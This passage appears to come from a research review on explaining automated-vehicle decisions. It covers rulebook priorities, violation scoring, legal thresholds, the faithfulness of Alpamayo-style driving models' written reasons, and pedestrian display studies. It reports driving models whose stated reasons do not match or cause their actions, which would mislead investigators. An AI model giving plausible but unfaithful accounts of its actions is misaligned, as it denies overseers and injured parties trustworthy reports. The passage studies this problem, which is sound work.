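Censi and colleagues ran a similar test with the planner for nuTonomy's research car, a Renault Zoe. They gave top priority to not getting stuck behind the stationary vehicle, so waiting was never the best option. When clearance ranked above lane keeping, the planned path crossed the lane boundary to leave enough room beside the vehicle. When they swapped the two, the path stayed in the lane and passed too close to the vehicle.

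Waiting can also be unlawful. In *On the Problem of Making Autonomous Vehicles Conform to Traffic Law*, Prakken (2017) points to a general ban in Dutch law on endangering or impeding traffic. He describes how Californian police stopped a Google car driving at 24 mph in a 35 mph zone with a queue behind it, and he thinks this would have been an offence in the Netherlands too. A designer who treats progress as a mere convenience may therefore be giving a legal duty the lowest priority.

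A designer can avoid the endless wait without ranking progress above the solid-line rule. Censi and colleagues let designers merge rules of equal rank into a weighted sum. Suppose clearance still ranks highest, a second over the line counts as much as 20 seconds of delay, and the lower score wins. Crossing, with 5 seconds of delay and 4 seconds over the line, scores 5 + (20 × 4) = 85. Waiting scores 60 if the planner calculates one minute ahead and 120 if it calculates two minutes ahead, so the first planner waits and the second crosses. A faithful explanation would have to include both the weight and how far ahead the planner calculated.

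The designer could also write the legal exception into the line rule, so that a lawful crossing gets a violation score of zero. The same priority order that made the car wait forever would then make it cross. The car crosses under either fix, but the explanation differs. Manas and colleagues suggest documenting breaches in the form "violated rule A to satisfy higher-priority rule B". For the van on a British road, that form would wrongly describe the crossing as an offence. The law lets a driver cross the line to pass a stationary vehicle when it is safe and necessary, so the accurate explanation is that the car used an exception.

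The suggested form does fit a car that crosses the line to overtake a cyclist riding at 12 mph, because the exception for cyclists covers only those riding at 10 mph or less. It may also fit a car passing the van on a Dutch road. Prakken's examples of illegal but socially acceptable actions include passing a stationary vehicle where changing lanes is forbidden and no traffic is approaching. The same manoeuvre can therefore need a different explanation in the Netherlands than in Britain.

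### Measuring the size of a violation

A rulebook requires a measure of how badly a trajectory breaks a rule, which a plain logical formula can't provide because it is only true or false. Signal temporal logic can provide one because it works with measured quantities such as distance and speed. For a rule that the gap must always be at least 1 metre, software subtracts 1 metre from the gap at each moment and keeps the lowest result. If the gap narrows to 0.2 metres as the car passes the van, the result is −0.8, which means the car broke the rule by 0.8 metres.

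Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026), in *ScenicRules*, a set of rules and simulated scenes for testing driving software, adapt this idea to crossing the centre of the road. Let *p*(*t*) be the patch of road that the car covers at time *t*, and *W*(*t*) the part of the road on the wrong side. The car obeys the rule if the two never overlap. Otherwise its violation score is the total overlap:

score = Σₜ area( *p*(*t*) ∩ *W*(*t*) )

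If the car in the example is 4.5 metres long, at most 0.8 × 4.5 = 3.6 square metres of it are over the line at any moment. With ten measurements a second for four seconds, the score is at most 144. With twenty measurements a second, the maximum for the same manoeuvre would be 288, so the score means little to someone who does not know the sampling rate.

The choice of measure can also change the decision. Chang and colleagues normally score clearance between vehicles by the largest shortfall, but they also try adding the shortfalls together. If one route passes a single van with 0.8 metres too little room, and another passes five parked cars with 0.3 metres too little room each, the second route is better on the largest shortfall (0.3 against 0.8 metres), but the first is better on the sum (0.8 against 1.5 metres). A company that calls a violation "minimal" should therefore state which measure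 it used.

Ignoring the size of violations gives odd results. Chang and colleagues describe a simpler measure called the error value, which adds up a weight for each broken rule. The weight is 2 to the power of the number of rules ranked below it. Under the order that made the car cross (collision, clearance, progress, line), the weights are 8, 4, 2 and 1. Waiting breaks only the progress rule and scores 2. Crossing breaks the line rule and also delays the car by five seconds, which breaks the progress rule, so it scores 3. The lower score is preferred, so the car waits, because the error value counts a five-second delay the same as a sixty-second one. To make the car cross, the designer would have to set a length below which delays don't count.

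### Who decides what is safe

Traffic law often uses terms whose application needs judgement, a vagueness known as open texture. The solid-line rule has at least two such terms, "safe" and "necessary". Even "stationary" needs a numerical definition if a sensor has to detect it. Manas and Paschke treat a vehicle as stopped if its speed is below 0.1 metres per second, while Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues (2020) use 0.01 in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*. A van rolling at 0.05 metres per second is stationary only by the first threshold, so whether a British car that crossed the line to pass it was within the exception would depend on which threshold was used.

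German law has a well-known example of open texture in the duty to keep a "sufficient distance" from the vehicle in front. Maierhofer and colleagues turned it into a formula for the gap a car needs to avoid a collision if the vehicle ahead suddenly brakes:

*d* = *v*² / 2*a* − *u*² / 2*b* + *vt*

Here *v* is the car's speed, *u* is the speed of the vehicle ahead, *a* and *b* are how hard each can brake, and *t* is the car's reaction time. They set *a* to 10 m/s², *b* to 10.5 m/s² and *t* to 0.3 seconds. When both vehicles travel at 108 km/h, the formula gives a distance of about 11 metres. Manas and colleagues mention a German rule of thumb, half the speedometer reading in metres, which gives 54 metres. Much of the difference comes from the reaction time, which is very short by human standards. With a reaction time of one second, the formula gives about 32 metres.

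A car following at 20 metres could therefore report that it kept a sufficient distance, and a police officer using the rule of thumb could report that it did not. Neither would have made a mistake in measurement or arithmetic. If the car's explanation includes the distance it treated as required, the officer can see at once that the reports differ because of how the law was interpreted.

Several groups could set these thresholds:

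- Engineers set them in most of this research. Manas and Paschke call theirs "user-defined", and so do Maierhofer and colleagues, although the latter also drew on court decisions and advice from lawyers.
- Human drivers could set them indirectly. Manas and colleagues describe a proposal to derive limits from recordings of how people drive. Censi and colleagues likewise suggest learning the minimum clearance from data, so that a car adapts to local habits.
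- Public authorities could set them together with industry. Prakken prefers this approach. He argues that nobody needs to program the full legal meaning of a vague term, because a workable policy for complying with it is enough. He adds that insurers' internal guidelines might help.

A threshold taken from data on human drivers would turn common offences into the standard. Maierhofer and colleagues checked recordings of more than 2,500 vehicles on German motorways and found that only 63% kept the safe distance, even with the short reaction time. About 78% kept to the speed limit, and 37% obeyed all the rules tested. But Manas and colleagues note that cars which follow the rules too strictly can disrupt traffic, and that aggressive drivers may exploit them.

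Stating the threshold is most important when an explanation uses the word "safe". Suppose the car takes four seconds to pass the van and moves forward 24 metres in that time, while an oncoming car at 30 mph covers 54 metres, so the gap between them shrinks by 78 metres. One company might allow the manoeuvre if the oncoming car is at least 90 metres away, and a more cautious one might require 150. If the oncoming car is 100 metres away, the first company's vehicle crosses and the second's waits. If the explanation is "The oncoming car was 100 metres away and the minimum is 90", an investigator can check the distance against video and dispute the minimum, whereas "The car crossed because it was safe" only repeats the legal conclusion.

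Prakken sees less need for explanations of this kind. He argues that the main task is to make the vehicle behave lawfully, and that if it does something wrong and the case goes to court, a log file of its internal actions may suffice. But a log of distances and speeds would not show that the minimum was 90 metres unless the company also stored the threshold in force that day. Prakken also points out that a car on the road has no legal opponent. After a crash there is one, who will want to know the basis for the 90-metre minimum.

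Passengers and other drivers don't need the number, but the people who decide whether the car acted lawfully should not have to work it out from the car's behaviour.

### Can a priority order excuse anything?

A sceptic could object that a company can justify any breach by choosing a suitable order of priorities. In the worked example, each of the three trajectories is best under some order. A company that writes down its order after an incident can choose one that favours what the vehicle did and make the decision look principled.

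Chang and colleagues describe a real incident in which a Tesla entered the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle. They present this as a case of ranking passenger comfort above staying on the correct side of the road. In their other example, a Waymo vehicle swerved and nearly entered the oncoming lane to avoid a scooter rider who had fallen in front of it. Both cases can be described as "broke rule A to keep rule B", but that description does not show whether B deserved to rank above A, or whether the software contained such a ranking at all.

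The ranking of rules can also serve the company's interests. In another nuTonomy test, two vehicles suddenly appeared ahead, one of them driving the wrong way in the car's lane, and the car could not avoid a collision. When all collisions counted equally, the planner swerved and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane, because that left more distance to brake and reduced the speed of impact. When collisions that were the car's own fault ranked as worse, the planner stayed in its lane and hit the wrong-way driver at a higher speed. The explanation "The car stayed in its lane, as the law requires" would be true, but it would omit that the car crashed at a higher speed because avoiding fault ranked above reducing the impact.

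A company can best answer the sceptic by publishing its order in advance. An auditor could then take the recorded scene, calculate the scores and check whether the car chose the best trajectory under that order. She could also compare incidents. If the car crossed the line for one van and waited behind another in the same conditions, something other than the order must have made the difference. Publishing the order would prevent the company from choosing a new one for each incident, though the order itself could still be bad.

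For this check to work, the company has to publish its scoring functions and thresholds as well as its list of priorities. The auditor also needs to know which trajectories the planner evaluated, because crossing the line looks unavoidable if waiting was not one of them. Like the validator in the Highway Code program, the check can give a wrong result if the vehicle's perception system makes a mistake.

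A published order may also leave gaps on purpose. Censi and colleagues want regulators to settle the most important priorities after public debate, especially those about safety and liability, and to leave the rest to manufacturers. They prove that a manufacturer can rank previously unranked rules, or add new rules at the bottom, without reversing any preference in the shared rulebook, so regulators can hold companies to a common minimum. But if the shared rulebook does not rank clearance against lane keeping, squeezing past the van and crossing the line are both consistent with it. Explaining why a particular car crossed would then require the manufacturer's own additions as well.

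This kind of check would save work for regulators and investigators, but not for the driver coming the other way.

### How much of traffic law the software covers

Censi and colleagues had about 15 rules in nuTonomy's production software in 2019. They estimated that covering all the traffic rules in Massachusetts or Singapore, down to not scaring farm animals, would take about 200 rules in a dozen priority groups. Published rulebooks are still far from that. *ScenicRules* has 19, which Chang and colleagues call the most extensive collection of formalised driving rules to date. RoTRA, the Manchester system, has many more but no violation scores. Manas and colleagues find that most research covers only part of the traffic code, such as motorway driving or basic signals.

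Some evidence suggests that the rules in *ScenicRules* are sensible. Chang and colleagues compared them with a public dataset of people's choices between trajectories and found that the scores and priorities agreed well with human judgement. They also found that existing driving software broke high-priority rules in their simulated scenes. The agreement with human judgement does not show that people would understand an explanation based on the scores, which would need a separate test.

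The most detailed recent example is a planner described in *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026). The paper lists 25 rules with their priority levels, violation conditions and thresholds, which is close to what an auditor would need. The auditor should still read the definitions. Two of the rules, on turn signals and lane selection, are placeholders that no trajectory can violate, so a perfect score on them is not evidence of compliance. Giving way to traffic that has right of way also has the same priority level as a limit on jerk, which is how abruptly the car's acceleration changes.

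Speed may also be a problem. Manas and Paschke needed about 2.7 seconds on average to check a rule, which they say may be too slow for use while driving. They suggest checking exceptions only when something triggers them, such as an approaching ambulance.

Many planners do not use explicit rules. According to *TrafficSignBench* (2026), a test of how well driving software obeys traffic signs, rule-based planners are easy to interpret but handle complex or unfamiliar situations poorly. Planners that learn from data are more flexible, but their training does not explicitly include traffic law. Developers often add a filter to reject unlawful trajectories after the planner generates them. Like the trace of the Highway Code program, such a filter can justify a crossing without explaining why the vehicle made it. The learned planner also has no order of priorities that its developer could publish.

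## Driving models that put their reasons into words

When a rule-based planner crosses a solid line to pass a stopped van, the rules it applied explain the choice. A neural network that learned from recordings of human drivers to turn camera images into a path may cross the line simply because those drivers did so in similar scenes, and it leaves no record of its reasons to read afterwards.

Some developers therefore train the network to generate a short written reason along with the path. The main open family of these "vision-language-action models" is Alpamayo, from the chip company NVIDIA, which wants cars to make decisions in a way that developers can "inspect, validate and trust". The Next Web's *Nvidia opens up Alpamayo 2, a driving model that reasons out loud* adds that regulators and courts will want reasons too, and that a car that can justify a swerve is easier to certify, audit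 and defend. But an engineer or a judge can rely on the written reason only if it names what made the car swerve.

### Where the written reasons come from

NVIDIA described the first of these models in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025). The company had 80,000 hours of driving from 25 countries, but the recordings did not include the drivers' reasons, so it added reasons afterwards. It produced 700,000 video segments, each with a short text that links a driving decision to its causes. NVIDIA calls this text a "chain of causation".

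Human labellers first watched only the two seconds before the driver's decision and listed whatever might matter, such as a pedestrian, the colour of a light, or whether a lane line was solid. They then watched the next six seconds, picked the decision from a fixed list, and wrote a reason using only items they had already listed. This order guards against hindsight, because a labeller who had seen the whole clip might blame the braking on a cyclist who appeared only after the driver braked. Only about a tenth of the labels are human-verified, and language models such as GPT-5 generated the rest by a similar procedure.

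All of these reasons are guesses by outside observers. The driver may have braked because of something the labeller never noticed. A model trained on such labels learns to generate what an observer would write about the scene, which is likely to be plausible whether or not it is faithful.

The labels also leave out most of the law. One listed decision is the "out-of-lane nudge", a brief, intentional crossing of a lane line to get around a blockage. For the broken-down van, a typical reason would be that the car nudged out of its lane because of a stopped van. This reason omits the exception that made the crossing lawful. The human labellers also discarded clips of illegal or unsafe driving, so the model had few human-written examples of how to explain a breach.

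### From the reason to the path

On the road, Alpamayo-R1 receives camera images and data on the car's recent motion, and generates its reason one word or word fragment at a time. A second network, the action expert, then generates the path. It starts with random values for acceleration and steering at 64 moments, a tenth of a second apart, and corrects them in small steps:

new values = old values + *δ* × *v*(old values, observations, reason)

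Here *δ* is the step size, and *v* is the correction the network learned from human driving. The correction can depend on both the observations and the reason, but the formula doesn't require it to depend much on the reason. According to *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026), the two networks have no separate interface between them. The action expert reads the language network's internal memory, which contains the processed images as well as the text, so a pedestrian in the images can affect the path directly, regardless of the text.

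### How NVIDIA measured agreement

NVIDIA knew that the reason and the path could contradict each other. In one example, the written reason was to stop at a stop sign and then accelerate, but the car stopped halfway and never moved off. The company therefore added a training stage that rewarded the model when the two agreed. Software sorted the path into simple movements, such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left", and extracted the intended manoeuvre from the text. The model scored 1 if the movements matched the manoeuvre in both speed and steering, and 0 otherwise. Another language model provided a separate reward by grading each reason from 0 to 5 against the labelled one.

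| Training | Grade for the reason (0–5) | Agreement of reason and path | Average path error (metres) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 |
| Plus reward for good reasons | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 |
| Plus rewards for good reasons and agreement | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 |
| Plus a safety reward as well | 4.4 | 0.83 | 1.94 |

When NVIDIA rewarded a driving model only for giving good reasons, the grades for its reasons rose by almost half, but the reasons became a worse guide to what the car would do. A developer who looked only at the grades would have thought the reasons had improved.

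The score of 0.85 comes from a small test model with half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) reports that the version of Alpamayo-R1 that NVIDIA released never had the reward training. Its successor, Alpamayo 1.5, did have that training and has about 10 billion parameters. NVIDIA's catalogue entry for Alpamayo 1.5 repeats the 37% improvement from the small model, followed by a leftover note: "TODO: update the number when have 10B model."

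Even a perfect agreement score would not show that the reasons were faithful, because the score doesn't measure what caused the action. If the taxi that braked for a bin bag had generated the text "Stop to give way to the ambulance", it would have scored 1, because its action matched the one in the text.

### The newest Alpamayo models

The current generation includes Alpamayo 2 Super, which has 34 billion parameters and is meant mainly for training smaller models. On a benchmark of driving reasons, NVIDIA reports a score of 0.433 for Super and 0.502 for GPT-5.5, a general-purpose language model. GPT-5.5 was not driving and had no decisions of its own to explain, so its higher score shows that the benchmark measures how well a reason fits the scene. NVIDIA does not report how often Super's reasons match the paths it plans.

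A much smaller model, Alpamayo 2 Edge, is designed to run inside the car. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) explains that the model generates a reason only when needed, to save computing power in routine driving. In a test of Alpamayo-R1, generating the text took 70 of the 99 milliseconds needed for each path. However, if the software treats a scene as routine and the car then makes an odd stop, there may be no written reason for it.

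It is unclear how much the reasons help with driving. In difficult scenes, the path error of *Alpamayo-R1*'s test model was 12% lower with reasons than without. But the driving model in KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026), which has only 68 million parameters, beats both Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo 1.5 in NVIDIA's own simulator. Training on reasons might also change a model's general habits without each reason affecting the action that follows it. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) found that models trained on "what if" reasoning swerved and changed lanes less often than models without that training.

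### Reasons that cite a traffic rule

Cai and colleagues designed a system that comes closer to giving a legal explanation. As Manas and colleagues describe it, one module searches the traffic laws for those that apply to the scene, and a language model interprets them to guide the planner. If the car approaches a school bus with flashing lights, the module retrieves the relevant law and the language model infers that the car should stop. The system distinguishes binding law from advice and can handle regional differences in the rules.

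For the same scene, Alpamayo might generate "Stop due to the school bus ahead". The system from Cai and colleagues would add the rule, which a police officer could look up. This makes the explanation easier to challenge, but not necessarily faithful. If the planner would have stopped anyway because a large vehicle was blocking the lane, the cited law justifies the stop but didn't cause it. Researchers could test for this by removing that law from the database and checking whether the car still stops. The language model could also misread the law, as happened when researchers had similar models translate the Highway Code.

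ORION, a research model from 2025, produces its text in three rounds of questions and answers, in which it describes the scene, lists the important objects, and then states a driving decision. It compresses the result into a single signal for the planner, so the planner never receives the words.

### How to test a stated reason

Suppose a car stops and its software generates the text "Stop for the pedestrian at the crossing". Researchers can test this reason in two ways:

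- **Change the scene.** They erase the pedestrian from the camera images and run the software again. If the car still stops in the same place, she was not what made it stop, unless something else in the scene would have been enough by itself.
- **Change the text.** They leave the images alone and replace the reason with "The path ahead is clear". If the path stays the same, the text had no influence on it.

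The first test bears more directly on faithfulness, because a text can correctly name the causes of an action without influencing the action. If the pedestrian in the images caused both the stop and the text, the text is correct. But if the text has no influence on the path, little ensures that the two will match, and another time the car could brake for a bin bag while the text mentions a pedestrian.

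In an early study with a cruder method, *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025), Song and colleagues trained driving models with and without written reasoning. Leaving out the reasoning made little difference to the planned paths, while leaving out data on the car's motion and route made them much worse. Song and colleagues suggest that the reasoning is a by-product of training. But Manalu and colleagues point out that comparing separately trained models cannot show whether a given model uses the reasoning it writes.

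### Changing the text

In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran ORION and two Alpamayo models in a driving simulator. They first checked whether each model's text agreed with its driving, and ORION did best. When its text called for acceleration at low speed, ORION planned to accelerate in 96.5% of cases. Alpamayo 1.5 almost always planned to hold its speed, whether its text called for accelerating or slowing down.

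Researchers replaced ORION's text at every step of a drive on an empty road with a text that had accompanied braking. The planned path became 0.44 metres shorter on average. Shuffling the words into nonsense shortened it by 0.43 metres, and repeating the single word "depicts" shortened it by 0.85 metres. ORION's planner had responded to features of the text unrelated to its meaning. The text and the driving had matched earlier because both responded to the same images.

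Alpamayo 1.5 responded to the meaning of the text. On an empty road, text about a car ahead made the vehicle slow down, and after 5.9 seconds it was 20 metres behind where it would have been without the text. Nguyen and colleagues then put obstacles in the simulated road and inserted a false statement that the road was clear. With a pedestrian near the kerb, the vehicle hit her in all four trials, although it stopped every time when the model used its own text. With a stopped car filling the lane, the false statement had no effect.

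They conclude that the more the text influences the path, the better it explains the path, but the more harm a mistake in the text can do, including causing a crash.

Manalu and colleagues tested four models on recordings of real roads. They altered the stated decision, for example by changing "nudge left" to "nudge right", and measured how far the path moved. Any change of wording might disturb a network a little, so they subtracted the effect of a harmless paraphrase:

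effect = *D*(path with altered reason, original path) − *D*(path with paraphrased reason, original path)

*D* is the average distance between matching points on two paths. The effect of blanking out the cameras served as a baseline for judging whether other effects were large. For Alpamayo 1.5, the strongest alteration to the text gave a *D* of 0.64 metres, about a fifth of the 3.28 metres from blanking out the cameras. The paths of ORION and a model called AutoVLA changed much more when the text was removed or replaced with meaningless filler than when its meaning was changed.

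A third study, *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026), found that in a single scene, Alpamayo 1.5 did not change its path when given reasons that called for contradictory actions. The main experiment covered 13 models and 7,285 questions about which objects in a scene affected the car and what would happen if something changed. Models that answered well did not plan better paths, and the correlation between accuracy and path error was close to zero, at −0.1. Answering "what if" questions about driving well is therefore poor evidence that a model uses the answers when it drives.

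The three results for Alpamayo 1.5 conflict less than they appear to. The model was trained on real footage, and Nguyen and colleagues warn that testing it on unfamiliar simulator images probably exaggerated the influence of the text. The text seems to matter most when the images give a weak signal, as with the pedestrian near the kerb. In a clear scene, the images largely determine the path, and the text describes the decision but has little effect on it.

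### Removing the object

Manalu and colleagues also ran the first kind of test. They used image-editing software to erase the object named in a model's reason, such as a stopped truck, from every frame, along with its shadow and reflections. They erased 157 objects named by Alpamayo 1.5, 164 named by Alpamayo-R1 and 104 named by AutoVLA.

The new reasons never treated the erased object as still present, so the text does depend on what the cameras show. But the new path did not always follow the new reason. In one example from Alpamayo 1.5, the reason changed from nudging right around a truck to nudging left for another vehicle, while the path stayed about the same.

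They then compared text and path in unedited scenes where the reason mentioned going left or right. AutoVLA's path ended on the stated side in 187 of 202 scenes from one dataset. Alpamayo 1.5's did so in 71 of 155 and Alpamayo-R1's in 59 of 121, both about the rate expected by chance. Some mismatches may come from the method, since a car that nudges slightly left as its text said, but on a road that bends right, could still end up to the right of where it was heading. Even so, the Alpamayo models' text would have been almost no help in predicting which way the car would go.

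AutoVLA shows that a model doing what its text says is not enough to establish that the text guided its driving either. It usually drove in the direction its text stated, but changing the meaning of that text had little effect on its path. Its reasons would convince an observer, even though they may have played little part in its decisions.

### Is an unfaithful reason worse than none in court?

Suppose a car with such a model brakes on an open road, and the driver behind runs into it and is injured. The stored text reads "Slow down for the pedestrian near the crossing", and the video shows a pedestrian there, but the network was reacting to a bin bag.

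There is a good argument that the injured driver would be better off with no text at all. The software generated the text before the crash, when nobody had a motive to invent an excuse, so investigators might trust it more than a later statement from the company and look no further. Checking the text against the video would not help, since the pedestrian was there. The object-removal results suggest this problem is more likely, because the models' reasons followed the visible scene closely even when their paths did not follow the reasons.

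A wrong text can still be useful. If it mentions a pedestrian and the video shows only a bin bag, it points to a perception error. NVIDIA recommends using the reasons this way, to work out whether a failure began in perception, reasoning or the choice of action. And if a car hits someone because its text wrongly described the road as clear, as in the simulator, that false description is part of a faithful explanation of the crash.

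The nearest equivalent to cross-examining a human driver is to rerun the model on the stored images, once with the pedestrian removed and once with the bag removed. Investigators would need the original images and the exact version of the software, and they would have to repeat each run several times because Alpamayo generates its paths from random starting values. An injured person could rarely do this without help from the company. NVIDIA publishes Alpamayo's parameters, but a carmaker that adapts the model could keep its own version private.

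For today's models, the objection holds when a company offers a written reason by itself as proof of why the vehicle acted as it did. The same text becomes useful when investigators rerun the model, because it gives them a specific object to remove. None of these studies tested how much weight judges or jurors would give such a text.

### Checking the action instead of the reason

Another approach is to ignore the model's reasons and have separate software check whether its actions were lawful. Whether a car broke the solid-line rule depends mostly on where it drove and what was around it. The formal rules that Manas and colleagues survey can apply to any recorded path, whatever produced it. Maierhofer and colleagues, for example, applied their rules to human drivers on German motorways, who had given no reasons.

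For the broken-down van, a checker could report that the line was solid, the van was stationary and the oncoming lane was clear for long enough, so an exception applied. A police officer deciding whether to issue a ticket could use this report even if the driving model's text was nonsense. The report would be a sound justification if its thresholds were fair and its facts did not come from the car's own perception software.

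Rules that depend on purpose are difficult to check. British law lets a driver cross the line *to pass* a stationary vehicle or *to avoid* an accident. If a localisation error made a car drift over the line just as it reached the van, its path could be identical to that of a car that moved out deliberately, so the checker would report a lawful crossing. That report is correct if the exception depends only on the car's position and surroundings, but wrong if the car must have crossed for one of those purposes. A court would also have to decide what counts as the purpose of a network that learned from examples.

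Like the Highway Code program, a checker that runs while the car is driving can supply part of a faithful explanation when it blocks a path, but it would not explain why the network proposed that path.

The checker is therefore well suited to deciding whether a car committed a traffic offence, but it cannot settle a claim that the car was defective. A car that brakes because it misperceives a bin bag may break no traffic rule, particularly if a pedestrian is nearby. Neither a report that the car drove lawfully nor a plausible explanation citing the pedestrian would reveal the error.

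## Experiments with pedestrians and passengers

A report on whether a car drove lawfully may help a police officer the next day, but not a pedestrian deciding whether to step off the kerb. An explanation helps her only if it makes that decision easier, quicker or safer. Researchers have mostly looked for such a benefit in external displays. *Rethinking External Communication of Autonomous Vehicles* (Tran, Dey and Tomitsch, 2026) reviewed 620 publications on the subject from 2014 to 2025. Pedestrians feature in 424 of them, human drivers in 73 and cyclists in 51. Other researchers have tested spoken and written explanations on passengers, who have more time and fewer decisions to make.

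### What the displays show

*Defining an Evaluation Method for External Human-Machine Interfaces* (2026) describes two designs for a car's front bumper. In the first, from the company Semcon, lights form a straight mouth while the car is moving. The mouth turns into a smile once the software has detected pedestrians, decided to give way and begun to slow the car. The second design shows "Don't Walk" and switches to "Walk" at the same point.

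Neither display gives a reason. "Walk" tells pedestrians what to do. A display could instead state the vehicle's intention ("Stopping") or add a reason ("Stopping for cyclist"). Only the message with the reason is an explanation in the sense defined earlier. Tekkesinoglu and colleagues report that the International Organization for Standardization recommends messages about intention. They also point out that any text is of limited use to people who don't know the language, can't see well or are too far away to read it.

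The number of studies that have tested reasons on people outside the vehicle is hard to establish. Tran and colleagues count 89 studies on the content of messages, a category that covers intentions, warnings, identification and the state of the vehicle, but they do not count reasons separately. Some of these studies come close to testing reasons because they compare displays that show what the vehicle has detected, what it intends to do, or both. A pedestrian who sees "Pedestrian detected" next to "Stopping" can infer why the vehicle is stopping. Tekkesinoglu and colleagues describe another close case, in which a display on the front of an automated vehicle warned human drivers of uncertain situations and increased their awareness and trust. But researchers have converged on simple visual signals of intention, so the best evidence on external displays is about what a vehicle will do next.

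### One light for three kinds of road user

In *eHMI for All*, Colley, Kopp and colleagues (2026) tested an intention signal on 40 people aged 21 to 30, most of them students. The signal, a band of cyan light on all four sides of the automated vehicle, pulsed slowly when the vehicle was going to give way. In virtual reality, each participant took the roles of pedestrian, driver and cyclist across 18 short scenes, half with the light and half without.

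The driving scene was a junction with no signs or traffic lights. Under German priority rules, the participant, a human-driven car and an automated vehicle each had to wait for one of the others, so nobody could go until one of them gave up priority. The automated vehicle did so by letting the participant turn.

Participants rated the mental demand of the scenes at 7.8 on a 20-point scale with the light and 10.2 without it. Their rating of how safe they felt rose from 0.6 to 1.6 on a scale from −3 to +3, and trust rose from 3.0 to 3.7 out of 5. The light changed behaviour less. Drivers entered the junction after 13.8 seconds with the light instead of 15.1, but cyclists took 20.2 seconds instead of 18.8. In some scenes the cyclists looked at the vehicle more when it had the light, which may have slowed them down. The light made no significant difference to when pedestrians stepped into the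 road.

Participants also felt they understood the vehicle better, with an average score of 3.9 out of 5 instead of 3.1. One of the four statements behind this score was "I was able to understand why things happened", although the light gave no reasons. Colley and colleagues report only the combined score, so the effect on that statement is unclear. Still, people who know only what a vehicle is about to do may feel they also understand why.

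The automated vehicle always gave way when the light pulsed, so the experiment could not show what people do when a signal is wrong. It is also unclear how intuitive the light is. According to the paper's main text, participants received no explanation of its meaning, but the introductory text in the appendix explains it.

### Displays in two lanes

In *Are eHMIs always helpful?*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) gave pedestrians a harder task. Their 45 participants, aged 20 to 28, had to cross two lanes of automated vehicles on a virtual road without traffic lights. The vehicles travelled at about 14 km/h, four seconds apart, and in each trial only those in one lane gave way. Some vehicles had no display, while others showed text about their own movement ("Braking" or "Driving") or an instruction ("Walk" or "Stop").

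Without any displays, participants waited an average of 11.7 seconds before crossing. The wait was shorter when only one lane had displays and longer when both did:

| Lanes with displays | "Braking" or "Driving" | "Walk" or "Stop" |
|---|---|---|
| Near lane only | 8.9 seconds | 7.6 seconds |
| Far lane only | 9.5 seconds | 9.1 seconds |
| Both lanes | 15.0 seconds | 13.6 seconds |

Participants' ratings of their workload followed the same pattern. According to Ye and colleagues' statistical model, displays in one lane cut the workload by 17% to 36%, while displays in both lanes raised it by 10% to 16%.

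The longer wait may have made pedestrians safer, because one lane of vehicles was not going to stop. But the extra workload is a drawback. With displays in both lanes, a pedestrian has to read two messages, work out which vehicles each applies to and combine them into one decision. An earlier experiment that Ye and colleagues cite found that mental load made no significant difference to how quickly or accurately people understood icons on a display, so combining messages may be harder than reading any one of them. If displays became common, most busy streets would resemble the trials with displays in both lanes, and adding a reason to every message would give pedestrians still more to read.

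### Messages that mislead

Ye and colleagues also looked for pedestrians who had relied on the wrong vehicle's message. They counted participants as misled if they spent unusually little time both watching and waiting for the vehicles that were not giving way. This happened mainly when a vehicle in the far lane correctly displayed that it was giving way, while vehicles in the near lane, which the pedestrian had to cross first, kept coming.

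In this situation, instructions led to more misjudgements than messages about the vehicle's movement did, probably because "Braking" describes one vehicle and stays true whatever the others do, whereas "Walk" looks like advice about the whole road. Yet participants rated the instructions as more useful and more satisfying, and the shortest average wait in the experiment was with "Walk" and "Stop" in the near lane. A company that chose its display based on people's preferences or waiting times could easily pick the one that misleads them more often.

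The same confusion could arise with a single vehicle. If a robotaxi stops for a pedestrian on its left and shows "Walk", a cyclist on its right may think the message is for him. Tran and colleagues found 13 studies on aiming a message at a particular road user.

There is less evidence about false messages. Ye and colleagues cite research suggesting that forceful instructions may prompt pedestrians to cross before it is safe. In their own sample, 72% trusted displays to improve safety, but only 38% said they understood such displays or had come across them before. Tran and colleagues classed 563 publications as mainly about external displays. Only 14 of these examined malfunctions, misleading signals, over-trust or similar problems, even though a wrong "Walk" message could get someone killed.

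### Is the vehicle's movement enough?

Some researchers doubt that automated vehicles need special displays. Pedestrians already judge a car mainly by whether it slows down, stops or edges forward. In early trials, researchers hid the driver so that the car seemed to be driving itself, and people mostly read its movements the same way. Movement also has an advantage over any display because it is the action itself, whereas a display can show "Stopping" while the brakes fail.

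A common argument for displays is that a vehicle's movement can be ambiguous. Colley and colleagues note that a vehicle may slow down to give way, to be cautious, or because its software is uncertain, and they argue that displays help most in such cases. *External Human-Machine Interface based on Intent Recognition* (2025) cites supporting studies in which displays made it easier to tell that a vehicle was giving way, particularly if it was moving slowly or its intention was unclear, and people started to cross sooner. Without a driver, people also lose the eye contact and gestures they use to settle doubtful cases.

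The reply is convincing when a vehicle has stopped or is in the last few metres before stopping. A robotaxi standing at a green light, for example, gives other road users no movement to interpret. A display adds little when a car is clearly driving on or braking hard.

The size of the benefit is uncertain because it depends on how researchers measure it. According to Tran and colleagues, virtual reality tends to produce clear, positive results, while results from physical prototypes and trials with hidden drivers are more mixed. Colley's and Ye's experiments both used virtual reality, and neither included anyone older than 30. Companies have also taken different approaches. Waymo has tried out a display in its cars' roof domes, and Mercedes-Benz has approval for turquoise lights that mark automated driving, but most automated vehicles in China seem to have no special display.

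### Explanations that help to resolve a conflict

In *Explain It for Safety*, Schwammberger, Rakow and colleagues from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology and the German Aerospace Center argue that an explanation should help resolve a dangerous conflict on the road as well as describe it.

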